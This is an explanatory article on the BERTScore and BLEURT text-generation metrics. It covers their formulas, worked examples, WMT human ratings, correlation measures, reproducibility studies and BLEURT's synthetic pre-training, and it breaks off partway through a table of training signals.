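# BERTScore and BLEURT: how two BERT-based metrics score generated text, and how far their scores can be trusted

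## What are BERTScore and BLEURT for, and how is such a metric tested?

BERTScore and BLEURT are automatic metrics for machine-written text. Each takes two sentences, a *candidate* (the machine's output, such as a translation) and a *reference* (a human's version of the same text), and returns a number that should rise as the candidate gets better. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) came from Cornell University and the company ASAPP, and *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) followed from Google Research. BERTScore compares the words of the two sentences by a fixed rule, using vectors from a pretrained language model, and needs no human ratings, whereas BLEURT is a language model trained on human ratings to predict the rating a person would give.

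Developers use automatic metrics because human evaluation is slow. In a human evaluation, annotators see a generated sentence, typically next to a reference, and rate how fluent it is and how well it conveys the meaning. Sellam and Parikh (2020), in *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT*, estimate that this takes dozens of people several days for a few thousand examples. A team that wants to try forty settings of a translation system can't repeat that process forty times. An automatic metric can score all forty while the systems are still in training, and it gives the same sentence the same score every time. BLEURT is short for "Bilingual Evaluation Understudy with Representations from Transformers", and "understudy" fits because the metric stands in for human raters.

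### Counting shared words

The older metrics count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate.

BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues proposed in 2002, was still the most widely used translation metric when BERTScore appeared. It measures n-gram precision, with a few corrections. Each n-gram in the reference can be matched only once, so a candidate can't raise its score by repeating a correct word. BLEU adds up the matches over the whole test set before dividing, usually for *n* from one to four, and takes the geometric mean of the results. It also penalizes very short candidates, which could otherwise reach perfect precision with a single safe word. ROUGE, a common choice for summaries, emphasizes recall. The measures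 in Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) count the n-grams, word sequences and word pairs that a machine's summary shares with summaries by humans.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of all this with the reference *people like foreign cars*. One candidate, *consumers prefer imported cars*, means nearly the same thing. The other, *people like visiting places abroad*, is about travel. The counts come out as follows:

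| Candidate | Single words, precision | Word pairs, precision | Single words, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| people like visiting places abroad | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| consumers prefer imported cars | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 |

The wrong sentence scores higher in every column. BLEU computed only up to word pairs would give it √(2/5 × 1/4) ≈ 0.32 and the good paraphrase 0. Full BLEU, with *n* up to four, gives both of them 0, because neither shares a run of three words with the reference and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. People who score single sentences therefore use a smoothed variant, SentBLEU. METEOR, a metric that also accepts shared word stems, synonyms and listed paraphrases, still ranks the wrong sentence above the good paraphrase.

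N-gram metrics also penalize some changes in word order too lightly. If the reference is *the road flooded because the dam broke* and the output is *the dam broke because the road flooded*, cause and effect are swapped, but all seven words and five of the six word pairs still match. The longer the clauses, the smaller the penalty for swapping them, because only n-grams that span a clause boundary can change.

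N-gram counting still has uses. Sellam and Parikh, who were introducing BLEURT as an alternative, acknowledge that overlap metrics are simple and consistent, need no training data, and can be very accurate when each candidate has several references. The case against these metrics is strongest when there is only one reference and when the systems being compared are about equally good.

### BERT, as far as the two metrics need it

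Both metrics start from BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. BERT takes text split into *tokens* from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, with common words kept whole and rarer words broken into fragments. Each token starts as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller published model and 1,024 in the larger. The vectors then pass through 12 layers in the smaller model and 24 in the larger. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens in the input, on both its left and its right.

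The output is a *contextual embedding* for each token, a vector that depends on the sentence around it. The word *bank* gets one vector in a sentence about rivers and a different one in a sentence about loans. Earlier methods stored a single vector per word, so they could not make that distinction. Each layer produces its own vectors, so anyone using them has to choose a layer, including for BERTScore.

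The vectors come from a model trained to fill in blanks. Devlin and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens in each sequence at random, and trained the model to predict the originals from the context. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol and either swapped the rest for random tokens or left them unchanged. The training needed no human labels. It probably helps with *foreign* and *imported* because words that could fill the same blanks tend to end up with similar vectors, even when they are spelled differently.

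BERT can also take two sentences at once. Devlin and colleagues put a special classification token, CLS, at the start of every input and a separator between the sentences. CLS stands for no word, and its vector in the last layer serves as a summary of the whole input. During the original training, BERT used this vector to predict whether the second sentence followed the first in the source text or came from elsewhere. This task is narrow, and Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the CLS vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning.

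*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train a pretrained model on a smaller set of labelled examples for one particular job. The developer adds one small output layer, and training then adjusts all the parameters, old and new. If the job is to predict a quality rating, the new layer turns the CLS vector into a single number, and each training step adjusts the model to bring this number closer to the rating a person gave. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than the original training. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any result in their paper within an hour on one of Google's TPU machines.

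There are two ways to build a metric from BERT. BERTScore leaves the model unchanged and compares its token vectors with a hand-written rule. BLEURT fine-tunes the model on human ratings and computes a score from the CLS vector.

### Where the human ratings come from

A good metric agrees with people. Machine translation researchers measure that agreement at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a contest between metrics alongside its contest between translation systems. *Remedy* (2025), a paper on a later translation metric, dates the metrics contest to 2008. The organisers give metric developers the source texts, the systems' translations and the reference translations. The developers send back scores, and the organisers compare them with human ratings of the same translations. According to *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019),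 the 2019 round drew 24 metrics from 13 research groups and covered 233 translation systems in 18 language pairs, with roughly 2,000 news sentences for most pairs.

The WMT ratings are also used to train fine-tuned metrics. By 2020 there were about 260,000 of them, the largest public set of its kind, all from news. Metrics like BLEURT are therefore tested on WMT data and also get most of their training ratings from it, which matters when interpreting their test results.

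In the years when BERTScore and BLEURT appeared, the ratings came from *Direct Assessment* (DA), in which a rater scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100. Some raters are harsh and others generous, so the organisers standardise each rater's scores before averaging them. In 2019, for most language pairs into English, anonymous crowd workers compared the translation with the reference, as the metrics do. For translations out of English, the raters were mainly machine translation researchers, who worked from the source text without a reference.

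*Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM) takes more work and better-qualified people. Professional translators mark each error in a translation and grade its severity, usually taking one point off for a minor error and five for a major one. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) use the example of the Italian sentence *Non parliamo italiano* ("We don't speak Italian"), badly translated as *I don't speak Spanish!* An annotator who counted the wrong language as major and the wrong pronoun as minor would give it −6. A DA rater might give it 25 or 10, without recording why.

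MQM is the more trustworthy of the two for good translations, where the differences are small and a crowd worker may miss them. It is also far more expensive, and WMT's practice has varied between the two. The rules of WMT's *Shared Task* for 2021 already listed agreement with DA as a secondary evaluation. In 2025 the organisers used MQM for two of 16 language pairs and, for the rest, a compromise called Error Span Annotation, in which the annotator marks errors but then sets the overall score on a slider. For the 2026 round, WMT (2026) announced a variant of that protocol. It also announced that the references, on which metrics like BERTScore and BLEURT depend, would come from corrected machine output or synthetic generation, whereas in 2025 professional translators still wrote them from scratch.

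### Measuring agreement

Researchers can test a metric's agreement with people at two levels. At *system level*, each translation system gets one human score and one metric score, both averaged over many sentences. At *segment level*, they compare human and metric scores for single sentences.

The usual measure at system level is the Pearson correlation. With *H* for the human scores of the systems, *M* for the metric's scores, and a bar for the mean,

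$$r = \frac{\sum_i (H_i-\bar H)(M_i-\bar M)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (H_i-\bar H)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i-\bar M)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and around 0 when the two sets of scores have no linear relation. WMT reports its absolute value because some metrics count errors, so their scores fall as quality rises.

Pearson's *r* has a weakness that matters a good deal here: one extreme point can produce most of it. In 2019 a standard version of BLEU reached 0.969 for English to German over all 22 systems. Ma and colleagues then removed the weakest systems step by step. With the best ten the correlation was below 0.5, and with the best six or four it was negative. A single very bad system had held up the headline figure. (With four points any correlation is shaky, so the negative value deserves little weight on its own. The slide is the more solid finding.)

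At segment level the common measure is Kendall's tau, which looks only at order. Take every pair of translations and check whether the metric and the humans put the same one on top. If they do, the pair is concordant; if they don't, it is discordant. Then

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{\text{concordant} + \text{discordant}}$$

A tau of 1 means full agreement on order, 0 is what coin-tossing would give, and −1 is a perfectly reversed order.

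DA scores for a single sentence are reliable only when many raters have judged it. WMT's standard is at least 15 judgements per translation, which the organisers were able to collect in 2017 but not in 2018 or 2019. For those two years they used a variant of tau called DARR, for "relative ranking" derived from DA. DARR compares only translations of the same source sentence, and it drops every pair whose DA scores differ by less than 25 points. The threshold comes from the rating scale, which has marks at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100.

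To illustrate the effect, suppose the reference is *The minister resigned on Tuesday*, and four systems produce the translations below. The last column gives an imaginary metric's scores.

| | Translation | DA | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The minister stepped down on Tuesday | 90 | 0.70 |
| B | The minister resigned Tuesday | 80 | 0.75 |
| C | The minister resigned | 50 | 0.60 |
| D | The minister resigned on Thursday | 20 | 0.65 |

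Four translations make six pairs:

| Pair | DA gap | Higher DA | Higher metric score | For tau | For DARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | A | B | discordant | dropped |
| A and C | 40 | A | A | concordant | concordant |
| A and D | 70 | A | A | concordant | concordant |
| B and C | 30 | B | B | concordant | concordant |
| B and D | 60 | B | B | concordant | concordant |
| C and D | 30 | C | D | discordant | discordant |

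Tau is (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33, and DARR is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.60. (Pearson's *r* on the same four translations is about 0.65.) Tau and DARR differ only because DARR leaves out one pair, A and B, on which the raters were close to undecided. The filter can also lower the score. If the metric had put A above B, tau would have been 0.67, and DARR would still have been 0.60.

If the metric had given C and D the same score, the 2019 rules would have counted the pair as discordant, because the humans saw a clear difference and the metric failed to show it.

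DARR gains reliability by discarding most of the data. For German to English in 2019, raters' scores yielded 239,220 pairs, and the filter kept 85,365. In many of the discarded pairs, the raters' scores differed only because of noise, but in many others one translation really was slightly better. A developer needs to detect such small differences when comparing two nearly equal versions of a system, and DARR contains no information about them.

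Figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same measure. WMT's official segment-level measure was Pearson's *r* in 2017 and DARR in 2018 and 2019. Sellam and colleagues report plain tau for all three years next to the official figure, so that at least one column is consistent. By 2025 WMT had replaced both official measures. Lavie and colleagues describe a "soft pairwise accuracy" for systems and, for segments, an accuracy over pairs of translations of the same source that allows for ties. The 2025 round still included BERTScore as one of the baselines for new metrics.

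## How does BERTScore compute its score?

After the pretrained model produces a vector for each token, BERTScore multiplies the candidate's vectors by the reference's to get a table of similarities, takes the largest number in each row or column, and averages those numbers. A reader can check these steps by hand on a short example.

### From token vectors to F1

The model's tokenizer splits the reference and the candidate into tokens. The model then processes the two sentences separately and turns each token into a contextual embedding, so a reference token's embedding doesn't depend on the candidate. BERTScore keeps the embeddings from only one layer and scales each to length 1. The dot product of two scaled embeddings equals their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

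BERTScore computes this similarity for every pairing of a reference token with a candidate token. Suppose the reference is *the cat slept* and the candidate is *cat dozed*. With invented similarities, the result looks like this:

| Reference token | *cat* (candidate) | *dozed* (candidate) |
|---|---|---|
| *the* | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| *cat* | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| *slept* | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The two occurrences of *cat* have a similarity of 0.95 rather than 1 because the words around them differ. *Slept* and *dozed* would not match in an n-gram metric, but here their similarity is 0.80.

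BERTScore then pairs each token with its most similar token in the other sentence. This greedy matching picks each token's partner independently, so several tokens can share one. Recall is the average of the largest value in each row (0.50, 0.95 and 0.80), which is 0.75. Precision is the average of the largest value in each column (0.95 and 0.80), which is 0.875. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.875 / (0.75 + 0.875) ≈ 0.81.

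In general, number the reference tokens from 1 to *m* and the candidate tokens from 1 to *n*, and write *S<sub>ij</sub>* for the cosine similarity of reference token *i* and candidate token *j*, the entry in row *i* and column *j* of the table. In this notation, the definitions by Zhang and colleagues are

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j} S_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i} S_{ij}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

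Recall drops when the candidate leaves something out, as it does here with *the*, and precision drops when the candidate adds something with no counterpart in the reference. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for translation. For image captions, recall alone agreed far better with human judgments, and they suspect that the judges cared mostly about whether a caption named the main objects. If there are several references, BERTScore compares the candidate with each one and keeps the highest score.

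If every similarity were 1 for identical words and 0 for different ones, the formulas would give ordinary single-word recall and precision. The example would then get a recall of 1/3, a precision of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.40. Most of the rise from 0.40 to BERTScore's 0.81 comes from crediting *dozed* as a near-synonym, but some comes from *the*, which adds 0.5 even though it has no close match.

BERTScore is sensitive to word order only because its embeddings are contextual. The formulas ignore order, so if each word had one fixed vector, a shuffled candidate would get the same score as the original.

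Greedy matching also lacks BLEU's rule that each n-gram in the reference counts only once. If the candidate repeated a word (*cat cat dozed*) and the similarities stayed the same, recall would remain 0.75 and precision would rise from 0.875 to 0.90. In a real run, the repetition would change the vectors, so the gain in precision might shrink or disappear, but the matching rule itself doesn't prevent it.

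BERTScore averages over tokens, not words, so a rare name that the tokenizer splits into four pieces counts four times, while a common word counts once.

BERTScore is fast for a metric that runs a large model. On a single consumer graphics card from 2017, Zhang and colleagues scored about 190 sentence pairs per second. A WMT test set of 2,998 sentences took 15.6 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for a standard BLEU program.

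### Weighting rare words

A plain average treats *the* and *slept* alike, although losing *the* does much less damage. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer an optional weighting by *inverse document frequency* (idf), which makes rare tokens count for more. For a test set with *M* reference sentences, the weight of a token *w* is

$$\mathrm{idf}(w) = -\log\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\left[w \in x^{(i)}\right]$$

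The symbol 𝕀 is 1 if the *i*-th reference contains *w* and 0 if it doesn't, so the weight is the negative logarithm of the share of references in which the token occurs. A token that occurs in every reference gets a weight of 0. One that occurs in none would get an infinite weight, and plus-one smoothing, which adds one to the counts, avoids this. With idf<sub>*i*</sub> for the weight of reference token *i*, recall becomes a weighted average:

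$$R_{\mathrm{idf}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{idf}_i\,\max_{j} S_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{idf}_i}$$

Imagine a test set of 999 references, of which 599 contain *the*, nine contain *cat*, four contain *slept* and none contains *dozed*. With one added to each count and to the total, the weights are log(1000/600) ≈ 0.51 for *the*, log(1000/10) ≈ 4.61 for *cat*, log(1000/5) ≈ 5.30 for *slept* and log(1000/1) ≈ 6.91 for *dozed*. Recall is then

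(0.51 × 0.50 + 4.61 × 0.95 + 5.30 × 0.80) / (0.51 + 4.61 + 5.30) ≈ 0.85

The missing article now has almost no weight, so recall rises from 0.75 to 0.85. Precision falls from 0.875 to 0.86 because *dozed*, the weaker of the two matches, is also the rarer word. F1 rises from 0.81 to about 0.86.

The idf weights come only from the references, so they are the same for every system on a given test set, but the same pair of sentences gets a different score in a different test set. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the weights become unreliable when there are few references. Their software leaves idf weighting off by default.

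In translation, Zhang and colleagues found that idf weighting gave a small gain in some cases and none in others. It helped clearly on image captions, where content words seem to matter more to the judges. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (Chen, Belouadi and Eger, 2022) tested whether the source of the weights matters by replacing them with weights from four random samples of 2,000 English segments. BERTScore agreed with human raters almost as well as with the original weights, so rough word frequencies seem to be enough, at least for English translation.

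### Rescaling against random pairs

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, but BERTScore's raw values fall mostly in the upper part of that range, so even unrelated sentences get fairly high scores. In *Assembling the Mind's Mosaic* (2026), a paper on turning brain recordings into sentences, a random baseline had a BERTScore F1 of 0.60 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, while the best configuration reached only 0.66 and 0.62. Zhang and colleagues suspect that raw scores are concentrated in the upper range because of how the models arrange their embeddings in space.

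Their remedy is to measure how high the floor is and subtract it. For each language and each model, they made one million pairs by putting together random sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. BLEU on these pairs is around zero. The average BERTScore over the pairs is the baseline *b*, and the rescaled score is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - b}{1 - b}$$

with the same formula for precision and F1. A pair that matches no better than random sentences now gets about 0, and a perfect match still gets 1. Scores below 0 are possible if a candidate does worse than the random average. With *b* = 0.5, the unweighted F1 of 0.81 in the cat example becomes (0.81 − 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.62. (Rescaling applies to the three numbers separately, so the new F1 is not quite the harmonic mean of the new precision and recall. Here those are 0.75 and 0.50, with a harmonic mean of 0.60.)

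Actual baselines can be much higher than 0.5. One example in the documentation of Zhang and colleagues has a raw F1 of 0.959 and a rescaled F1 of 0.759, which implies *b* ≈ 0.83 for RoBERTa-large, the default English encoder. (RoBERTa is a version of BERT with an improved training recipe.) The raw scores between random text and a perfect match therefore span only about 0.17. Rescaling stretches that range about sixfold, so a raw gain of 0.005 becomes a gain of about 0.03.

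Rescaling is linear, so it doesn't change the ranking of systems or the correlation with human ratings. Zhang and colleagues present it only as a way to make scores easier to read. But the baseline *b* varies widely between encoders, so comparing raw scores across encoders can be misleading. They used multilingual BERT to score a system translating into German. Its raw F1 was 0.867 and its rescaled F1 was 0.656, so *b* was about 0.61. Another system, translating into English, had a raw F1 of 0.943 and a rescaled F1 of 0.664. The two systems differ by 0.076 in raw F1 but by only 0.008 after rescaling.

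### Human ratings chose the layer

The formulas work with the embeddings from any layer, and the choice of layer affects how well the scores agree with people. Zhang and colleagues made the choice by trying the layers one after another. For each model, they computed F1 with each layer, measured the correlation with human ratings of single translations from WMT 2016, and kept the layer that did best. The ratings covered 560 translations into English from each of six languages, or 3,360 in all. (WMT 2016 had no English-to-Chinese data, so they used the 2017 ratings for the Chinese model.)

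| Model | Layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base, uncased | 12 | 9 |
| BERT large, uncased | 24 | 18 |
| BERT multilingual | 12 | 9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 17 |
| XLNet base | 12 | 5 |
| XLNet large | 24 | 7 |

In BERT and RoBERTa, the best layer is about three quarters of the way up. It is lower in XLNet, which is trained to predict words in a shuffled order. In all of these models, the correlation drops markedly in the final layers. A plausible reason is that the last layers work toward predicting a hidden word, a narrower task than representing what the visible words mean.

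BERTScore doesn't require its users to supply human ratings, but human ratings did help shape it. The ratings determined only which layer of each model BERTScore uses, out of a dozen or two dozen, whereas fine-tuning would have adjusted every parameter. This left little room for overfitting to the 3,360 rated translations. The main tests in the BERTScore paper also used data from a different year, WMT 2018.

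Human ratings also affect the choice of encoder. The software now supports about 130 models, and Zhang and colleagues recommend a large DeBERTa model (DeBERTa is a later relative of BERT) over their own default because its scores correlate best with human evaluation, again on the WMT 2016 data. They are therefore searching about 130 models and all their layers using the same few thousand ratings. The search doesn't train anything, so "matching metric" is still a fair label, but the winning model's correlation is probably slightly higher on those ratings than it would be on new ones.

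A bigger worry is that the ratings all come from translation. For judging whether two answers to a question mean the same, *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021) found that unmodified BERTScore agreed best with people at the first two layers, although the choice of layer made little difference. For *FFCI*, a framework for evaluating summaries, Koto, Baldwin and Lau (2020) repeated the layer search on summarization data instead of relying on the translation settings. Most users probably don't repeat the search. The BERTScore wrapper from Hugging Face, whose library of language models is widely used, defaults to the layer tuned on WMT 2016.

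### Greedy matching against optimal transport

Greedy matching is a crude rule, and a more principled one was available when BERTScore came out. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed the *Word Mover's Distance* in 2015. It treats each sentence as a fixed amount of weight spread over its tokens and asks how cheaply one can move the weight of one sentence onto the tokens of the other. Moving weight between similar tokens is cheap, and moving it between dissimilar ones is expensive. Written out, with *C* for the table of costs and *F* for the amounts moved,

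$$\min_{F \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}F_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j F_{ij} = f_i, \quad \sum_i F_{ij} = \hat f_j$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the weight on token *i* of one sentence and *f̂<sub>j</sub>* is the weight on token *j* of the other. The two conditions, which greedy matching lacks, require each token to send or receive exactly its own weight, so one token cannot serve as the match for every token in the other sentence.

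In the cat example, each of the three reference tokens has a weight of 1/3 and each of the two candidate tokens a weight of 1/2. If the distance between two tokens is one minus their similarity, the plan with the smallest total distance moves all the weight of *cat* to *cat* and all the weight of *slept* to *dozed*. The remaining token, *the*, is more similar to *cat* (0.50) than to *dozed* (0.40), but *cat* can take only another 1/6, so the other half of the weight of *the* goes to *dozed*. The average similarity is (0.95 + 0.80)/3 + (0.50 + 0.40)/6 ≈ 0.73, slightly below the greedy recall of 0.75.

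*MoverScore* (Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, 2019) combined this transport rule with BERT embeddings a few months after the first version of BERTScore appeared. Zhao and colleagues proved that BERTScore's precision and recall are mover distances without the optimization. Their full metric had an average correlation of 0.743 with human ratings of single sentences at WMT 2017, compared with 0.719 for BERTScore.

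But MoverScore also differed from BERTScore in other ways. It used a BERT model trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, combined the last five layers, and ignored punctuation and all but the first fragment of each split word. When Zhao and colleagues gave both rules the same embeddings from the ninth layer, greedy F1 and transport over single words differed by at most 0.005 on four language pairs. They conjecture that contextual embeddings make the matching rule less important because each vector already contains information about the whole sentence.

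Zhang and colleagues then took MoverScore apart and added its improvements to both rules step by step, on the same WMT 2017 data. These are the correlations averaged over the seven language pairs:

| Setting | Optimal transport (single words) | Greedy matching (BERTScore F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT, no idf | 0.698 | 0.717 |
| With idf | 0.713 | 0.718 |
| With idf, several layers, extra-trained encoder | 0.735 | 0.741 |
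| The above, without punctuation and later word fragments | 0.737 | 0.739 |

The improvements raise both columns, and the gap between the columns nearly closes. In the last row, greedy matching is ahead on five language pairs and transport on two. The gains in MoverScore came mostly from the encoder and the way it combined layers, and BERTScore can take over both. (Why an encoder with that extra training should do better is a matter for the comparison with fine-tuned metrics.)

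Both of these comparisons come from people with a metric of their own to defend. The study by Chen and colleagues carries more weight here, partly because one of its three authors, Steffen Eger, was also an author of MoverScore. They ran BERTScore, MoverScore and a third metric, BaryScore, on one and the same BERT model. (BaryScore also measures a transport distance, after a more elaborate way of merging the layers.)

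| Test data | BERTScore F1 | MoverScore | BaryScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2015 (Pearson) | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.748 |
| WMT 2016 (Pearson) | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.694 |
| WMT 2017 (Pearson) | 0.718 | 0.718 | 0.709 |
| WMT 2018 (Kendall's tau) | 0.354 | 0.350 | 0.339 |

BaryScore leads slightly in the first two years and comes last in the other two. Chen and colleagues doubt that the more complicated alignments have any critical effect. Greedy matching only takes the maximum of each row and column, whereas transport solves an optimization problem for every pair of sentences, so greedy matching is the sensible default until someone shows a steadier gain from a more complicated method.

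### Settings that change the score

The BERTScore of the same sentences changes with the model, the layer, and whether idf weighting and rescaling are used. The software by Zhang and colleagues therefore prints a line of text with these settings next to the scores. They call this line a hash code and ask users to publish it with their results. A typical one begins with `roberta-large_L17_no-idf`, which stands for the model, layer 17 and no idf weighting. The rest gives the versions of the BERTScore package and of the library that runs the model, followed by the word "rescaled" if the user has switched rescaling on.

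The choice of encoder matters most. *EASSE-DE* (2024), which presents a toolkit for evaluating simplified German text, reports much higher BERTScores with a multilingual encoder than with an English-only one for the same outputs. A higher score from a different encoder therefore doesn't mean that the outputs are better or that the encoder is more accurate. The choice of encoder can also affect how well BERTScore separates good outputs from bad ones. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) tested whether BERTScore could tell valid outputs from versions with deliberately added noise, and found that with some encoders it did no better than random guessing.

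A study may need different encoders for texts of different lengths. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024), which examined whether language models can review scientific papers, used a DeBERTa model to compare short explanations and a BART model to compare full reviews, because some of the reviews were too long for DeBERTa. BERT, RoBERTa and similar models accept at most 512 tokens, including two special markers, so BERTScore cuts off everything after the first 510 tokens of a text, and the rest has no effect on the score. BERTScores from different encoders can't be compared with each other, and readers wouldn't know that a study had used two unless it named them.

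Small details of tokenization also affect the score. Zhang and colleagues note that extra spaces between words add tokens in RoBERTa, and that the faster version of a tokenizer gives different scores from the standard one. However, BERTScore avoids a long-standing problem with BLEU, whose value depends on how the user splits the text into words beforehand. In *EASSE-DE*, switching to a different word splitter changed BLEU but not BERTScore, because the encoder does its own splitting.

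The hash code is worth printing because anyone who repeats an experiment from its written description alone may use the wrong model. In an appendix to the original paper, Zhang and colleagues describe the encoder behind a set of German-to-English scores as the uncased base version of BERT, but the hash code in their footnote is for RoBERTa-large, layer 17. The scores fit the hash code, since the raw and rescaled values imply a baseline of 0.831, the same as in the RoBERTa-large example in the software's documentation.

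Many papers omit these details. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 102 papers from two 2023 conferences and counted 634 uses of automatic metrics, including 40 from the BERTScore family and 10 from BLEURT's. The papers named the software library for only 34.2% of the metric uses at one conference and 42.6% at the other. These percentages are approximate because the annotators agreed only moderately on this question in a trial round. Schmidtová and colleagues recommend reporting the library, its version, the tokenizer and any preprocessing.

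### Attempts to reproduce published results

Chen and colleagues closely reproduced BERTScore's WMT 2018 results. Using the original code, they got an average tau of 0.354, against the published 0.353. No language pair differed from its published value by more than about 0.003, and repeated runs of the evaluation script themselves differed by 0.001 to 0.002.

Chen and colleagues had more trouble reproducing the results of BERTScore's rivals. For MoverScore, they matched the published results exactly for five of seven language pairs, but were 0.012 lower for Finnish and 0.031 lower for Latvian. MoverScore's developers explained privately that they had preprocessed those two languages differently, which was not documented in the paper or the code. The BaryScore paper gave MoverScore an average correlation of 0.698 on WMT 2015, but Chen and colleagues got 0.735 with the same kind of encoder,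 which cut BaryScore's lead over MoverScore from about 0.05 to 0.013. They could reproduce most of the numbers approximately, but not the conclusion that the newer metrics were better than BERTScore.

The worst case was SentSim, a metric that extends BERTScore to compare a translation directly with the source text, without a reference. Its code read the wrong column of a data file, so the published correlations were with the translation system's confidence in its output instead of human ratings. After the correction, the correlation for English to German fell from 0.48 to 0.06, and SentSim's average dropped below baselines that it had appeared to beat.

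Chen and colleagues also tested different preprocessing steps. Removing stopwords (very common words such as *the* and *of*) had the largest effect and mostly made the metrics worse. In English and Chinese, it affected BERTScore, which doesn't normally remove stopwords, more than MoverScore. Changing how word fragments are handled mattered most in Turkish and Russian, whose words take many endings. Chen and colleagues advise metric developers to keep preprocessing to a minimum and use the same steps for every metric in a comparison. They also advise testing on the datasets that competitors used, and checking that a competitor's metric reaches its published results before claiming to beat it.

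## How is BLEURT trained?

BLEURT uses human ratings to adjust every parameter of BERT, whereas BERTScore uses them only to choose a layer. For the earliest of BLEURT's tests, only 5,360 ratings were available to train a model with 340 million parameters. Sellam and Parikh call training directly on the public ratings brittle, because a metric's developer can't control which subjects or which years' systems people will use it on. They therefore first train the model on millions of machine-made sentence pairs scored by existing metrics and models, and then on the human ratings.

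| Stage | Text | What the model learns to predict | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's own pretraining | books and Wikipedia | hidden words, and whether one sentence follows another | 3.3 billion words |
| Synthetic pre-training | altered Wikipedia sentences | nine signals from existing metrics and models | about 6.5 million pairs |
| Fine-tuning | WMT translations | the rating a person gave | 5,360 to 147,691 ratings |

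### The model

BLEURT is BERT with one more layer on top. Its input is a single sequence containing the CLS token, the reference, a separator and the candidate. BERT adds a learned vector to each token to mark which sentence it belongs to, and self-attention runs across both sentences. From the first layer onward, the vector for *June* in the candidate can therefore depend on *May* in the reference, whereas BERTScore compares the two words only at the end, in its table of similarities.

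With *v* for the CLS vector in the last layer, the predicted rating is

$$\hat y = Wv + b$$

In the larger model, *v* has 1,024 numbers, so *W* and *b* add only 1,025 parameters. Fine-tuning minimizes the average squared error over the *N* rated pairs,

$$\ell_{\text{supervised}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - \hat y_i)^2$$

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the human rating of pair *i*. A prediction that is off by 0.4 costs four times as much as one that is off by 0.2.

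The formula doesn't limit the score to a fixed range. The scale comes from the ratings in the training data, so different versions of BLEURT give different scores to the same pair of texts. Google Research says in its documentation that scores from BLEURT-20, the later multilingual version, are roughly between 0 and 1 but sometimes fall outside that range.

Sellam and colleagues trained a version of BLEURT from each of the two published sizes of BERT. Both versions are "uncased", meaning they convert all text to lower case, so neither distinguishes *US* from *us*.

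### Altered Wikipedia sentences

Synthetic pre-training needs sentence pairs that look like references and candidates. Collections of related sentence pairs already existed, but Sellam and colleagues thought they might lack the mistakes that text generators make, such as omissions, repetitions and nonsensical substitutions. So they took 1.8 million segments of Wikipedia as references and altered them automatically in three ways to get about 6.5 million candidates.

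*Mask-filling* uses the task that BERT originally learned. The program hides some words of the sentence and BERT fills the gaps, which usually gives a fluent sentence with a different meaning. The masks, at most 15 per sentence, are either scattered or cover one continuous stretch. Choosing the likeliest word for each gap independently can produce repetitions such as a row of commas, so the program uses beam search, which keeps the eight best partial fillings at each step and returns the most probable complete one.

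*Back-translation* uses models to translate the sentence into another language, here German, and back into English. The result is usually a paraphrase. When the models make a mistake, the result is also useful, because it contains the kind of error that a real translation system would make.

*Word dropping* deletes random words from sentences that one of the other methods has already altered. Sellam and colleagues applied it to about 30% of these sentences. They drew the number of words to delete uniformly, up to the length of the sentence, so a ten-word sentence may lose one word or nearly all of them. This prepares BLEURT to score output that is cut short or almost empty.

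### Nine signals for each pair

No person rates these pairs. A program attaches nine signals to each, 15 numbers in all:

| Signal | Numbers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1 | shared n-grams |
| ROUGE | 3 | shared n-grams (precision, recall, F-score) |
| BERTScore | 3 | greedy matching with BERT-large (precision, recall, F1) |
| Back-translation likelihood (four signals) | 4 | translation models for French and German |
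| Entailment | 3 | BERT fine-tuned to classify sentence pairs |
| Back-translation flag | 1 | the record of how the program made the candidate |

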